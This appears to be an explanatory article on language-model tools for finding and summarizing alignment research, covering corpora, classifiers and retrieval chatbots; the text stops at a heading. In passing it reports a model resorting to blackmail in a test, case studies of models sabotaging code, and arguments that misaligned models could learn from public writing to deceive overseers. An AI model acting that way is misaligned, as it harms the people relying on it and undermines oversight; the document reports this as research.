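# Language models as tools for navigating and summarizing alignment research

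## What problem are these tools meant to solve?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behavior, goals and values, and notes that current work focuses more on behavior. Some alignment research is mathematics about idealized decision-makers, some is experiments on working models, and some is argument about what future systems might do.

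A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. This ability lets it answer questions, summarize documents and hold a conversation, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers and newcomers now use language models to find, summarize and explain writing about alignment. The tools range from searchable collections to chat assistants that draw their answers from such collections and programs that write whole literature reviews. People build these tools because the field is hard to read, partly because of where researchers publish and partly because of how they write.

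### Where the field publishes

Alignment has no central journal. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, written by the founders of a planned one, criticizes each of the existing venues. Traditional journals are slow, and their reviewers often do not know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences move faster but favor short-term gains in capability over understanding. Workshops sometimes accept good work, but they filter poorly and do not give authors a formal publication. A lot of research therefore goes straight online as preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review), technical reports or forum posts. A few of these get deep scrutiny, and many get no expert review. Riedel and MacKinlay's *An Alignment Journal*, the project's first announcement, adds that attention on forums tends to follow trends and hype.

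People starting a journal have a reason to find fault with existing venues, but reference lists in the field support the view that the research is scattered. For example, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper about one way of training models to behave as intended, cites posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's alignment blogs as well as preprints.

Much of the discussion takes place on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public web forum. Its team launched the more selective Alignment Forum in 2018, and both sites run on the same database. According to the Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, between 50 and 100 members could post there without review in 2021, and everyone else needed a member or an administrator to promote their work. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand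 posts and nine thousand comments, and the team hoped the site would become the field's archive and library.

Alignment research appears in many places. Laboratories publish on their own sites. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carried case studies of models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. When Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected the literature for *Understanding AI alignment research*, they included books, newsletter summaries, wiki entries, and transcripts of lectures and interviews. Their work fed into the public Alignment Research Dataset.

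The Alignment Forum recommended four series of posts to beginners. In a comment under the list, a reader who arrived in late 2021 described taking the advice literally and starting with the first series, *Embedded Agency*. The reader found it a confusing introduction, though they came to appreciate it later. They also didn't know that anything important existed outside the four series. Another commenter pointed out that by then the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This is a single case, but the reader had two separate problems: finding what to read and understanding it.

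### Research debt

The second problem is research debt, a term that predates the tools. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares it to technical debt in software, where programmers who write code quickly and badly create more work later for themselves or their successors. When researchers publish an idea in its first rough form and move on, each reader has to do the work of making it understandable. Olah and Carter call this work interpretive labor, and research debt is the interpretive labor that has accumulated because nobody has done it.

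They describe four kinds of debt, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page reproduces in full:

- **Poor exposition.** Nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so each reader struggles through a bad one. This is so common that people take it for the natural difficulty of the subject.
- **Undigested ideas.** Most ideas start out rough. They get much easier once someone finds the right analogies and the right way of thinking about them, and often nobody does.
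- **Bad abstractions and notation.** A field gets stuck with the first formalism anyone tried. In physics, an object with extra electrons counts as negative.
- **Noise.** There are too many papers and no easy way to filter or summarize them. A reader often wants one plain sentence about what a paper shows and has to fight the paper to get it. Olah and Carter think noise is the main way in which experts feel the debt.

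These problems need different solutions. Better search and short summaries help with noise. If the exposition is poor, someone needs to rewrite the explanation. An undigested idea is harder to fix because there is no good version to find or copy, so someone has to think it through. Olah and Carter explicitly count a lack of digestion as research debt, or at least a lack of digestion in public, because individuals often have a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have shared.

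Their argument about effort is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the effort one person spends explaining their ideas, and *b* the effort a reader spends understanding one other person's. In a group of *N* people who all try to follow each other, each person spends about *a* + *bN*, so the group spends about *aN* + *bN*². Because the effort of reading grows with the square of the field's size, people in a field that grows from 20 to 200 spend ten times as much effort in total on explaining their ideas and a hundred times as much on understanding each other's.

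By the same arithmetic, if an author spends an extra hour explaining something well, sixty readers need to save only a minute each to make up for it. Olah's example is his blog, where an average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total (rounded to 30 in the essay). The trouble is that the time saved goes to other people rather than to the author who spent the extra hour.

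In a field of 200 researchers, nobody really reads the work of all the other 199. Olah and Carter expect that when following everyone takes too much effort, people will specialize, and the field will fragment into groups that find it hard to build on each other's work.

Distillation, the opposite of research debt, means rewriting research so that it is easier to understand, often with better concepts and notation. Olah and Carter argue that good explanations often transform the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they doubt that researchers can delegate the work to non-experts. They also think plenty of people would like to distill research but lack a career path and colleagues who count it as a research contribution.

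Alignment does have some distillers, who write posts explaining other people's work. The AI Alignment Forum page lists examples such as *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, on a demanding mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, and *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*. It also lists a *Call For Distillers*, which suggests that there were too few. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) argues that explanation has fallen behind the production of new knowledge in research generally. This fits what alignment researchers report about their own reading, though nobody seems to have measured the gap. Oderinwale proposes "cognitive compilers", a broad effort to translate technical work into its most accessible forms.

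### What alignment researchers wanted in 2022

In March 2022 a team from AI Safety Camp, a program in which small groups work on safety projects, asked alignment researchers how they worked and what tools would help them. Logan Riggs, jacquesthibs, Jan and janus posted the results to LessWrong on 19 December 2022 (GreaterWrong, 2022). The survey opened eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team wrote its questions with GPT-3 in mind and expected most researchers to underrate that model's abilities. Although dated, the survey is still a useful record of what researchers wanted before the products existed.

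The sample was only 22 people, who could skip any question. They had answered an appeal from a team that said it planned to build research tools, so they were probably friendlier to the idea than the field at large. About half used the Alignment Forum as their main outlet. The team used GPT-3 to extract the key points from the free-text answers, so parts of the published results are early machine summaries of alignment researchers' views.

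Reading was among the largest uses of respondents' time, along with discussion, writing and brainstorming. But those who program experiments spent by far the most time coding and debugging, which one put at 70 to 75 percent of their interpretability work. Another respondent estimated 20 percent for reading and 50 percent for programming. Other quoted estimates were perhaps 10 percent for reading and 20 percent for staring into space and letting ideas come.

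Asked about bottlenecks, respondents complained that there were too many papers and posts, that relevant ones were hard to find, that the signal-to-noise ratio was getting worse, and that texts took a long time to understand. One entry under mathematics was "Infra-Bayesianism is scary". The complaints mostly resemble what Olah and Carter call noise and, to a lesser extent, what they call poor exposition.

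The team then asked respondents which of several possible tools would make them more productive, assuming each one worked. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favorite alignment researchers that could comment on their drafts. This fits their other answers, in which they rated conversation and feedback very highly and most often named talking to others as the source of their insights. Respondents also wanted summaries of alignment research, but were less interested in a mirror of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments written by GPT.

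In their own words, respondents asked for a chatbot attached to each paper that could answer questions about it, and a better search tool and recommender. One wanted to find out whether someone had already had the same idea "but with different names for everything". This is hard to do with a keyword search, which finds only the words the searcher already knows, because the field's writers come from several disciplines and coin terms on forums. The same respondent got little out of other people's writing and thought it would help a lot to have a person sit down and explain it all.

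Not everyone expected these tools to help. Two people worried that writing assistants would add to the volume of half-digested posts and make good ones harder to find. In the closing comments, one respondent suspected that tools for understanding large bodies of scientific literature would not speed up alignment much, because the real bottleneck might be understanding strange and half-formed ideas held by a few people who know what they are doing. Another comment was from someone who ignores most of the Alignment Forum and follows a few known authors.

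If this is right, it limits what any literature tool can do, because a summarizer works only from text. When the better version of an idea exists only in its author's head, an hour with the author is more useful than any number of summaries of their posts. People may have wanted simulated researchers as a way around this limit, but a simulation built from someone's published writing starts from the same text.

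### The worry about dual use

A tool that speeds up alignment research will probably also speed up work on making AI more capable, and the team regarded faster capabilities work as a danger. It therefore planned to tailor its tools to AI safety, keep most of the project private, and withhold anything useful for both kinds of work. It did, however, make its collection of alignment texts public.

The forum post *Take 2: Building tools to help build FAI is a legitimate strategy* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older term for aligned AI) raises the same problem, although its author thinks it makes sense for some people to direct such tools toward alignment. The likely products are better autocomplete, smart literature search and code assistants, which everybody wants.

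There is little reason to keep a summarizer of alignment posts private now that anyone can paste a post into ChatGPT. More recently, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argued that current models are aligned well enough for ordinary capabilities work to make them better at alignment research. The commenter's example was that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with empirical alignment work than Opus 4.1. This argument is unlikely to reassure people whose main fear is faster capabilities progress.

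### From wishes to working parts

Most of the wishes in the survey now correspond to a standard technique. Embeddings address the wish to find one idea under several names. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "deceptive alignment" can then find an older post about a "treacherous turn", a closely related worry that an AI will behave well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Similar lists do not mean that two texts agree, since a post and its rebuttal may have very similar lists.

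In follow-up interviews, some researchers asked for a chatbot that cites the relevant papers when it answers. The usual approach is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting a system draw on other sources, such as web search results or a company database, while producing its answer.

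An agent is a language model that takes many steps by itself. For example, it searches, opens a page, decides what is missing and searches again. In 2022 the team asked respondents what they would do with hundreds of copies of themselves, and one wanted the copies to digest everything on alignment and report which research paths looked valuable. At least one research setup now routinely does something like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" agents first write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the survey and spend up to 48 hours trying to fix a given alignment failure.

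All of these techniques are prone to hallucination, in which a language model states something false or invented in the same confident tone as something true. The best-known example in scholarship is a reference to a paper that does not exist. Looking up sources first gives the model material to work from, but the model can still misreport it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* guarded against this by using AI to discover relevant literature, which the researchers then read themselves. This saves the effort of finding a paper but not the effort of understanding it, which is *b* in Olah and Carter's formula.

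## What do the collections of alignment writing contain, and what do they miss?

A literature tool can only find what is in its collection, or corpus. The AI Safety Camp team that surveyed researchers in 2022 produced the first large public corpus of alignment writing. Later collections differ from it mainly in how their makers chose what to include, and each method misses a different part of the field.

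### The 2022 corpus

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner and colleagues gathered just over 6,000 texts that they counted as alignment research. Many of the papers came from arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their preprints.

| Kind of text | Number |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts from blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
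| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries from a newsletter on alignment | 420 |
| Papers and reports from outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The collection also includes texts for comparison: about 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,679 AI papers that the alignment papers cite, and 1,000 quantum physics papers. The whole collection, including some papers added later, comes to about 53.5 million words.

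The team included some websites in full. Of the 1,326 blog posts, 479 came from the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, and 278 from Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness. So even the core of the corpus contains a fair amount of writing that few people would call alignment research.

The team then used embeddings to map the field. It ran the title and abstract of each Forum post and arXiv paper through SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns text into an embedding of 768 numbers. It reduced each embedding to two numbers, so that every text became a point on a flat map, and sorted the texts into groups with a standard method called k-means. K-means starts with a chosen number of centers and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the middle of its group and repeats both steps until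 the groups stop changing.

K-means returns as many groups as its user asks for. The team settled on five after checking how much tighter the groups became with each extra one, and named them after looking at who had written the texts:

- **Agent alignment:** systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward.
- **Alignment foundations:** formal and conceptual groundwork.
- **Tool alignment:** systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
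- **AI governance:** how society can best manage the arrival of advanced AI.
- **Value alignment:** working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it.

The group names are the team's interpretation, but the map showed that theoretical work, including governance, tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work on agents and language models tended to appear on arXiv. Someone who collected only arXiv papers in 2022 would have missed most of the largest group, alignment foundations. Stuart Armstrong (154 texts), Scott Garrabrant (95) and Abram Demski (94) wrote much of it.

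### A classifier for missing papers

In the first version of the data, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, while Forum posts kept increasing. The team suspected it had missed newer papers, because it had started from an existing list of papers from 2020 and extended the list by hand.

To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from the 1,679 papers they cite. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to turn a paper's embedding into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The team trained it on 80 percent of the papers and tested it on the rest.

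On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.75. This means that, given a random alignment paper and a random other paper, it scores the alignment paper higher three times out of four. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

The AUC measures how well the classifier ranks papers. It doesn't give the share of accepted papers that are relevant, which also depends on the cutoff and on how common relevant papers are in the pile. If a cutoff accepts 40 percent of alignment papers and 4 percent of all others, roughly 80 percent of the accepted papers would be relevant in a pile like the test set, where about three papers in ten are on alignment. In a pile of 10,000 papers with only 200 on alignment, the same classifier, with the same AUC and cutoff, would accept 80 alignment papers and 392 others, so only 17 percent of the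 accepted papers would be relevant.

The team chose a cutoff score of 75 percent after looking at how Forum posts scored and inspecting individual papers. It applied the cutoff to arXiv's main AI category and added the 4,621 papers that passed, more than six times as many as people had picked by hand. A score of 75 percent doesn't mean that a paper has a three in four chance of being relevant, because the classifier was trained on a set with an unusually high share of alignment papers. The share of added papers that are relevant could still be much higher than in the example, because the classifier was trained on difficult cases, papers that alignment researchers cite, and it reliably rejected quantum physics papers. But nobody seems to have measured that share.

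The method is also somewhat circular, because a classifier trained on an existing selection finds more papers like the ones already in it. Even a highly relevant new line of work will tend to score low if it has its own vocabulary and little resemblance to the first 707 papers.

### The Alignment Research Dataset today

Volunteers at AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site also known as Stampy, took over the corpus and turned it into the Alignment Research Dataset. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is titled *AI Alignment Research Dataset* and gives a count of 14,271 documents, far fewer than the 2022 release, which contained tens of thousands of LessWrong posts. The volunteers include only selected posts from LessWrong and from the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They still scrape whole blogs, and they have added readings from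 an introductory course, videos, and individual documents that people suggest.

Forum posts make up a large part of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*. Its file listing shows about 137 megabytes from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong together, compared with 117 megabytes of arXiv papers. The maintainers warn that the LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk" and advise care when training models on them.

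The dataset has been maintained unevenly. The public code for collecting the documents was not updated from early July 2024 until at least November of that year, according to StampyAI's GitHub page. On LessWrong in 2026, the maintainer said that the Hugging Face copy was out of date because they had put off updating it, that they were the main bottleneck, and that the code was now more useful than the copy. Anyone who downloads the dataset from Hugging Face will therefore miss recent work in a field that changes quickly.

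The maintainer also said that the code does not yet collect comments. The dataset has a field for the number of comments on a post, but not for their text. This is a serious gap because alignment researchers do much of their reviewing in comment threads, and a reader who finds a post in the dataset may never learn that someone refuted it underneath. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, an EA Forum post about data for training research assistants, suggests that comments could help teach an AI to judge and improve its own ideas. The post also notes that finished documents show little of how researchers got from one step to the next, and adding comments would only partly fix that.

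### Collections that language models helped to choose

By 2025 the field had grown enough that people wanted models to help select what to include. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in an annual series listing who is working on what. According to its *Methodology* page, the team gathered about 3,300 links. It searched arXiv for terms such as "AI alignment" and "AI safety", took all papers by about 120 researchers, and added every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post filed under AI.

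A language model then filtered the links for relevance and sorted them by research agenda. The team found "systematic omissions" in the results, so it ran a more cautious machine filter and then went through the links again by hand. The review included about 800 links. The team also tried having AI revise the team's classification of the field to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good". These are the team's impressions, reported without error rates, and models have improved since.

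The human reviewers miss things too, and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone can already write a paper about. They left out private documents and chat servers, and say that a paper's absence from their review is not strong evidence that it doesn't matter.

In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety went further and had Claude read the papers. The builder wanted to compress each paper into an entry so short that an AI with a specific problem could go through all the entries and decide which papers to open. The selection had three steps:

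1. Claude searched for AI safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350 "seed" papers.
2. The builder collected every paper that cited at least three of the seeds, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety and wrote a summary and tags for each.

The database now holds close to 4,000 papers published since 2020. To save money, the builder had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about 70 percent of them and Opus 4.6 the rest. The models also scored each paper for novelty and usefulness, but the builder advises against relying on these scores.

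This method can miss blog posts almost completely. Citation databases are built around the reference lists of academic papers. If the database doesn't record the links in a LessWrong post, a post that discusses and links to ten of the seeds counts as citing nothing and fails at the second step. The builder says anything outside arXiv is underrepresented. Readers found that the database had nothing from Distill, the online journal that published *Research Debt*, and lacked two papers from the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish.

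A paper from 2020 had far fewer seeds to cite than one from 2025, and the builder suspects that most of the gaps are in 2020 and 2021. The search also finds only papers that cite the seeds and ignores the older papers that the seeds cite.

The rule of three citations favors topics that were well represented among the seeds. Suppose a paper has an independent 5 percent chance of citing each seed on its topic. The paper then has an 88 percent chance of citing at least three seeds if the topic has 100 of them, but only about a 1 percent chance if it has 10. Real citations aren't independent, and papers also cite work outside their own topic, so the actual gap may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction. A small mathematical topic discussed mostly on forums is at a disadvantage both because it is small and because most of the discussion is on forums.

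The builder has begun adding forum posts and blogs, starting from the Stampy team's code. But the builder also thinks that most of the papers already in the database are not substantive and that their number makes the good ones harder to find. More coverage won't solve this problem, which Olah and Carter would call noise.

### Scry

Scry avoids most of these choices by indexing nearly everything. Its developer launched it in 2025 with *Announcing Scry*, which describes a research tool covering the EA Forum, arXiv, the technology forum Hacker News, an archive of tweets and other sources. *Show LW*, a post for LessWrong readers, adds LessWrong to the list.

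The developer reports in *Show EA* that the index had grown to 500 terabytes by September 2026, about a million times the size of the Alignment Research Dataset. It includes the full text of 90 million academic papers, citation data, more than 94 percent of Reddit, billions of video transcripts and 59 million filings with the US financial regulator. It also covers most of the forums, blogs, comments, mailing lists and company sites in what the developer calls "the tech/nerd/wealthy supercluster". Users search it through their own AI assistant, which writes the database queries.

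If these figures are right, Scry should fill many of the gaps in the smaller collections, including comments and blog posts. But nobody has sorted the alignment research from the rest of its 500 terabytes, so users have to filter for it in every query. The index also includes whatever machine-written posts the forums contain. A newcomer who doesn't yet know what belongs to the field may be better off with 14,000 documents that someone chose.

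Even Scry can't index writing that nobody makes available. Kirchner and colleagues noted in 2022 that alignment researchers also exchange ideas through instant messages and semi-public manuscripts. Some people want more of this private exchange. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes that people who think of a new way for AI to go wrong should tell only those in a position to act on it, because public posts end up in the data that models learn from. The post admits that this would make it harder for outside researchers to work on the risks that leading groups take most seriously.

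### Should models learn from alignment writing at all?

A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, a long first stage of training on a large part of the internet. What it learns there is also a kind of collection, since the model can answer from it without searching. Some safety researchers have argued that developers should keep alignment writing out of the pretraining data.

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argues for the removal on security grounds. To deceive its overseers, a misaligned model would need to know that it is in training, what behavior people want, and roughly how they might test it or inspect its internal workings. Alignment researchers discuss all of this in public. The crude version of the proposal would drop LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv's machine learning papers from pretraining, which the author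 guesses would remove about 80 percent of the risky material.

Such a model might be a poor assistant for alignment research, so the author proposes training in stages. Developers would first build a model without the material and check that it was safe, and only then train a specialized helper on alignment research. Even the helper would not see the exact protocols for testing it.

Alex Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) suggests that training a model to predict essays about AIs with bad goals teaches it to expect bad goals of itself, which makes it more likely to adopt them. Turner wants developers to test for this and adjust their training data. After a reader worried that people would use the idea to silence critics of AI, Turner added a note saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions.

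Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training several small models from scratch, varying only the amount of text about AI in the training data. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. When a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, the rate fell to 31 percent. Keeping the ordinary text and adding invented documents about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9 percent. On a second set of questions, which the invented documents had not covered, the rates were 40, 22 and 6 percent.

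The experiment supports Turner's general idea, but it provides little evidence about alignment research in particular. The filter removed about 9 percent of all pretraining text, including general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from forum posts and papers. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about its own models. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because it had learned from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

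Some people doubt that this matters much. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once it's switched off. Turner replied to a similar objection that a model can know what deception is without having learned that AIs like itself deceive, and that the aim was never to hide the existence of deception. One commenter agreed with Turner that such text probably makes near-term models more likely to deceive, but doubted that this mattered in models less intelligent than people.

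*Alignment Pretraining* found that filtering reduced misaligned choices, but one of its researchers wrote in the paper's LessWrong discussion that the team did not expect to recommend it. They thought filtering would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which would harm automated alignment research and the advice that models give to policymakers and the public. The team didn't measure this loss. The filtered model scored almost as well as the unfiltered one on seven general tests, but none of them covers alignment research. The team's view on recommending filtering appears in a comment, so the Alignment Research Dataset would not have collected it.

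The closest evidence on what a filtered model could still do comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data to remove texts on biology that could be used in weapons. The models lacked this knowledge, and further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) did not fully restore it. They could still use the information when someone supplied it, for example through a search.

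If alignment writing works the same way, the plan to train a specialized helper later may be harder than it sounds. The entire 2022 corpus contained about 89 million tokens. People have written a lot since then, and developers can repeat or rephrase texts, but teaching a model the subject late might take more material than exists. A filtered model with a search tool could still answer questions about alignment from the passages it found. But it would have little knowledge of its own, so if a collection held a post but not the comment refuting it, the model would probably repeat the post's claim uncorrected.

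## How does an assistant answer a question from the alignment literature?

Most assistants that answer questions about alignment use retrieval-augmented generation. Three students at McGill University, Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, built one of the first, a website called AlignmentSearch, in 2023. It was their entry for a $5,000 bounty that LessWrong user ArthurB had offered in *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* for a chatbot that could talk newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment.

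It worked in six steps:

1. Cut every document in the collection into blocks of about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 words.
2. Attach the author's name and the title to each block.
3. Compute an embedding for each block and store it.
4. When a user asks a question, compute its embedding and find the blocks with the most similar embeddings.
5. Put those blocks into a prompt, along with the question and instructions for citing sources.
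6. Have ChatGPT write an answer with links to the documents.

The first three steps happen once, before anyone asks a question. The students used the Alignment Research Dataset, which then ended in June 2022, and paid about $50 to embed all 1.2 gigabytes of it. Later tools mostly change one or two of these steps, and each step can fail in a different way.

### Cutting and labeling the text

The version of ChatGPT available to programmers in early 2023 could handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, including its answer. That left room for at most 18 blocks, while a single long forum post could fill the whole prompt. Short blocks also make the search more precise, because the embedding of a long post blends all its topics.

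The disadvantage is that cutting separates sentences that belong together. Writers on alignment often make a claim in one paragraph and limit it in the next, or explain an argument at length before rejecting it. AlignmentSearch added some padding to each block, which helps when the qualification is in the next sentence but not when it comes three paragraphs later. The developer of Scry, the very large index described earlier, tries to cut at the ends of sentences and paragraphs and lets neighboring blocks overlap by about 20 percent, which is only a sentence or two because the blocks are about 164 tokens long.

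A paragraph by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, rarely contains his name, so the label on each block helps someone who asks for his view on interpretability find what he wrote about it. But the label names the document's author, who may be describing someone else's view. For example, a critic might spend a paragraph explaining Christiano's position in order to attack it. That paragraph contains Christiano's name and a summary of his view, so it will probably match the question well, and the attack may be in the next block.

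### Searching by similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. If the question's embedding is *q* and a passage's is *p*, and each has *n* numbers, then

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|*q*| × |*p*|),

where |*q*| = √(*q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ²) is the length of *q*, and |*p*| is the same for *p*. Dividing by the lengths means that only the direction of each embedding matters. Two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

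Suppose someone asks, "Can debate keep a superhuman AI honest?" (Debate is a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges.) The embedding model that AlignmentSearch used gives each text 1,536 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the question be (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, and let the collection contain three invented passages:

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
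|---|---|---|
| A supporter's post: "Debate favors honest AIs, because lies are harder to defend." | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| The next block of the same post: "All this assumes that the judge can follow the argument." | (0, 0, 3) | 3 / (3 × 3) = 0.33 |
| A critic's post: "Supporters think debate will keep even a superhuman AI honest." | (7, 6, 6) | 32 / (3 × 11) = 0.97 |

The numerator for the supporter's claim is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. The critic's paraphrase comes first because it almost repeats the question.

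If the program takes the two closest passages, ChatGPT gets the paraphrase and the supporter's claim, but not the qualification about the judge or the critic's objection, which comes in a later block. It would probably answer that debate keeps AI honest and cite two sources. Both links would work, but one of the sources argues the opposite. The numbers here are made up, but real embeddings can also put a view and its rebuttal close together.

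Embeddings only partly solve the problem of one idea having several names. An embedding model trained on general text may handle the field's jargon poorly. One such term is "mesa-optimization", which is when a trained model itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its developers wanted. The students planned to train an embedding model on alignment texts to handle such terms better. They also wanted to try HyDE, a method in which a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the program searches for passages similar to it. This answer is more likely than a newcomer's question to contain the right jargon, if the language model's training data included it.

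A word can also have several meanings. When Xyra (2025), Scry's developer, presented the tool on Hacker News, a reader pointed out that "optimization" probably means different things on arXiv, LessWrong and Hacker News, and asked whether the search could distinguish these meanings. A more detailed question gives the embedding model more context, but a newcomer may not know which details to add.

Similarity also doesn't measure quality. A confused post about debate can be as close to the question as a careful one. AlignmentSearch left out LessWrong posts with negative karma (a score based on readers' votes), but a weak post with positive karma could still rank above a strong one. The students also planned to favor a set of question-and-answer pairs written by the AISafety.info volunteers.

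### Writing the answer

For a follow-up question, AlignmentSearch's prompt also included the user's last four questions and the chatbot's previous answer. The students kept this history short to save room for sources. They described the results as a massive improvement over ordinary ChatGPT and at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing, which ran on stronger models. They based this on reading answers and did not run a formal test.

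An early commenter on LessWrong tried the site for a few minutes and found that it had trouble with basic questions, such as "Why do people think AI is an existential risk?" The answer began with a superintelligent AI that improves itself and turns humans into paper clips. It then cited the same source to say that some people consider the risk too vague to worry about, defined technical AI safety research, and ended with the argument that human power could grow rapidly without adding to existential risk. It never explained why an AI might want to do any of this, or why people might be unable to stop it.

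The individual statements may well have come from the retrieved passages. But specialists rarely explain the basic argument to each other, which is probably why a search for "AI" and "existential risk" finds many passages that mention the risk only in passing. A model told to answer from such passages will tend to string them together. Without them, ChatGPT might have given a better answer from what it had learned in training.

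The commenter suggested leaving out posts with few upvotes, being more opinionated about what to include, and adding a button for reporting wrong answers. The students agreed that the criticism was sometimes true, but called it "a very solvable problem". They said they saw fewer such errors with the full dataset, which was not yet on the site, and expected better embeddings and prompts to help further.

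### The Stampy chatbot

In the discussion of ArthurB's bounty, one commenter expected carefully curated information to remain much more valuable than even a fairly good chatbot. AISafety.info tried to combine curated information with a chatbot. AlignmentSearch's site eventually lost access to OpenAI's models, and the students directed users to AISafety.info's chatbot, Stampy.

*Chatbot with Your Data* (2023), by a developer who had also built a prototype for the bounty, describes how several of the teams began working with the Stampy volunteers. The developer had earlier used a system that answered by copying a few words from a passage, but found it slow and its answers unsatisfying, so the prototype used ChatGPT instead. However, copied words can't misreport the source in the way a rewritten answer can, though they may miss the point of the question.

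markov (2023), in *AI Safety Chatbot*, announced the joint version that December and warned that it might give inaccurate information despite its references. According to a reply under *AI Safety Chatbot*, it ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. It followed nearly the same steps as AlignmentSearch. Users could choose between three levels of difficulty, which changed the instructions to the model but not the passages. Technical terms came with one-sentence definitions that people had written, and each answer ended with links to related questions that the volunteers had answered themselves.

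AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that Stampy now shows a human-written answer if the site has one, and generates an answer only if it doesn't. The site's volunteers have written most about the basics, so this suits basic questions, which AlignmentSearch handled badly. This approach works only if the program recognizes when a user's question matches one on the site.

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* describes what someone connected with the project saw in screen recordings of people using the chatbot between early June and early August 2024. One user typed "What is instrumental convergence?" by hand and got a generated answer, even though the site had a human-written one. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals can lead an AI to seek the same things, such as resources.) The reviewer suggested matching questions by meaning, which embeddings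 are well suited to do.

Some generated replies began "Based on the sources provided" when the model had received no sources. The reviewer traced this to a bug in how the program summarized the conversation and thought it explained nearly all the strange behavior in the recordings. Many of the affected chats were developers' own tests. But users would find a bug like this hard to notice, because the model answers from what it learned in training while writing as if it had sources.

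Other, more visible problems included author names that appeared twice in references and an error message in response to a question about whether AI would kill everyone. One user had to rephrase a question several times before Stampy interpreted it correctly. By then Stampy ran on Anthropic's Claude, and the reviewer found its answers satisfactory when outsiders asked sincere questions, such as a game programmer's request for advice on moving into AI safety. The notes contain no record of anyone checking an answer against its sources, so the reviewer may only have meant that the answers looked reasonable.

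Users of AISafety.info rarely asked a second question, and when they did, they almost always picked one the site suggested. This makes the first answer very important. The site tells users to check the sources when in doubt, but people who leave after one answer are unlikely to do that.

### LessWrong's chat test

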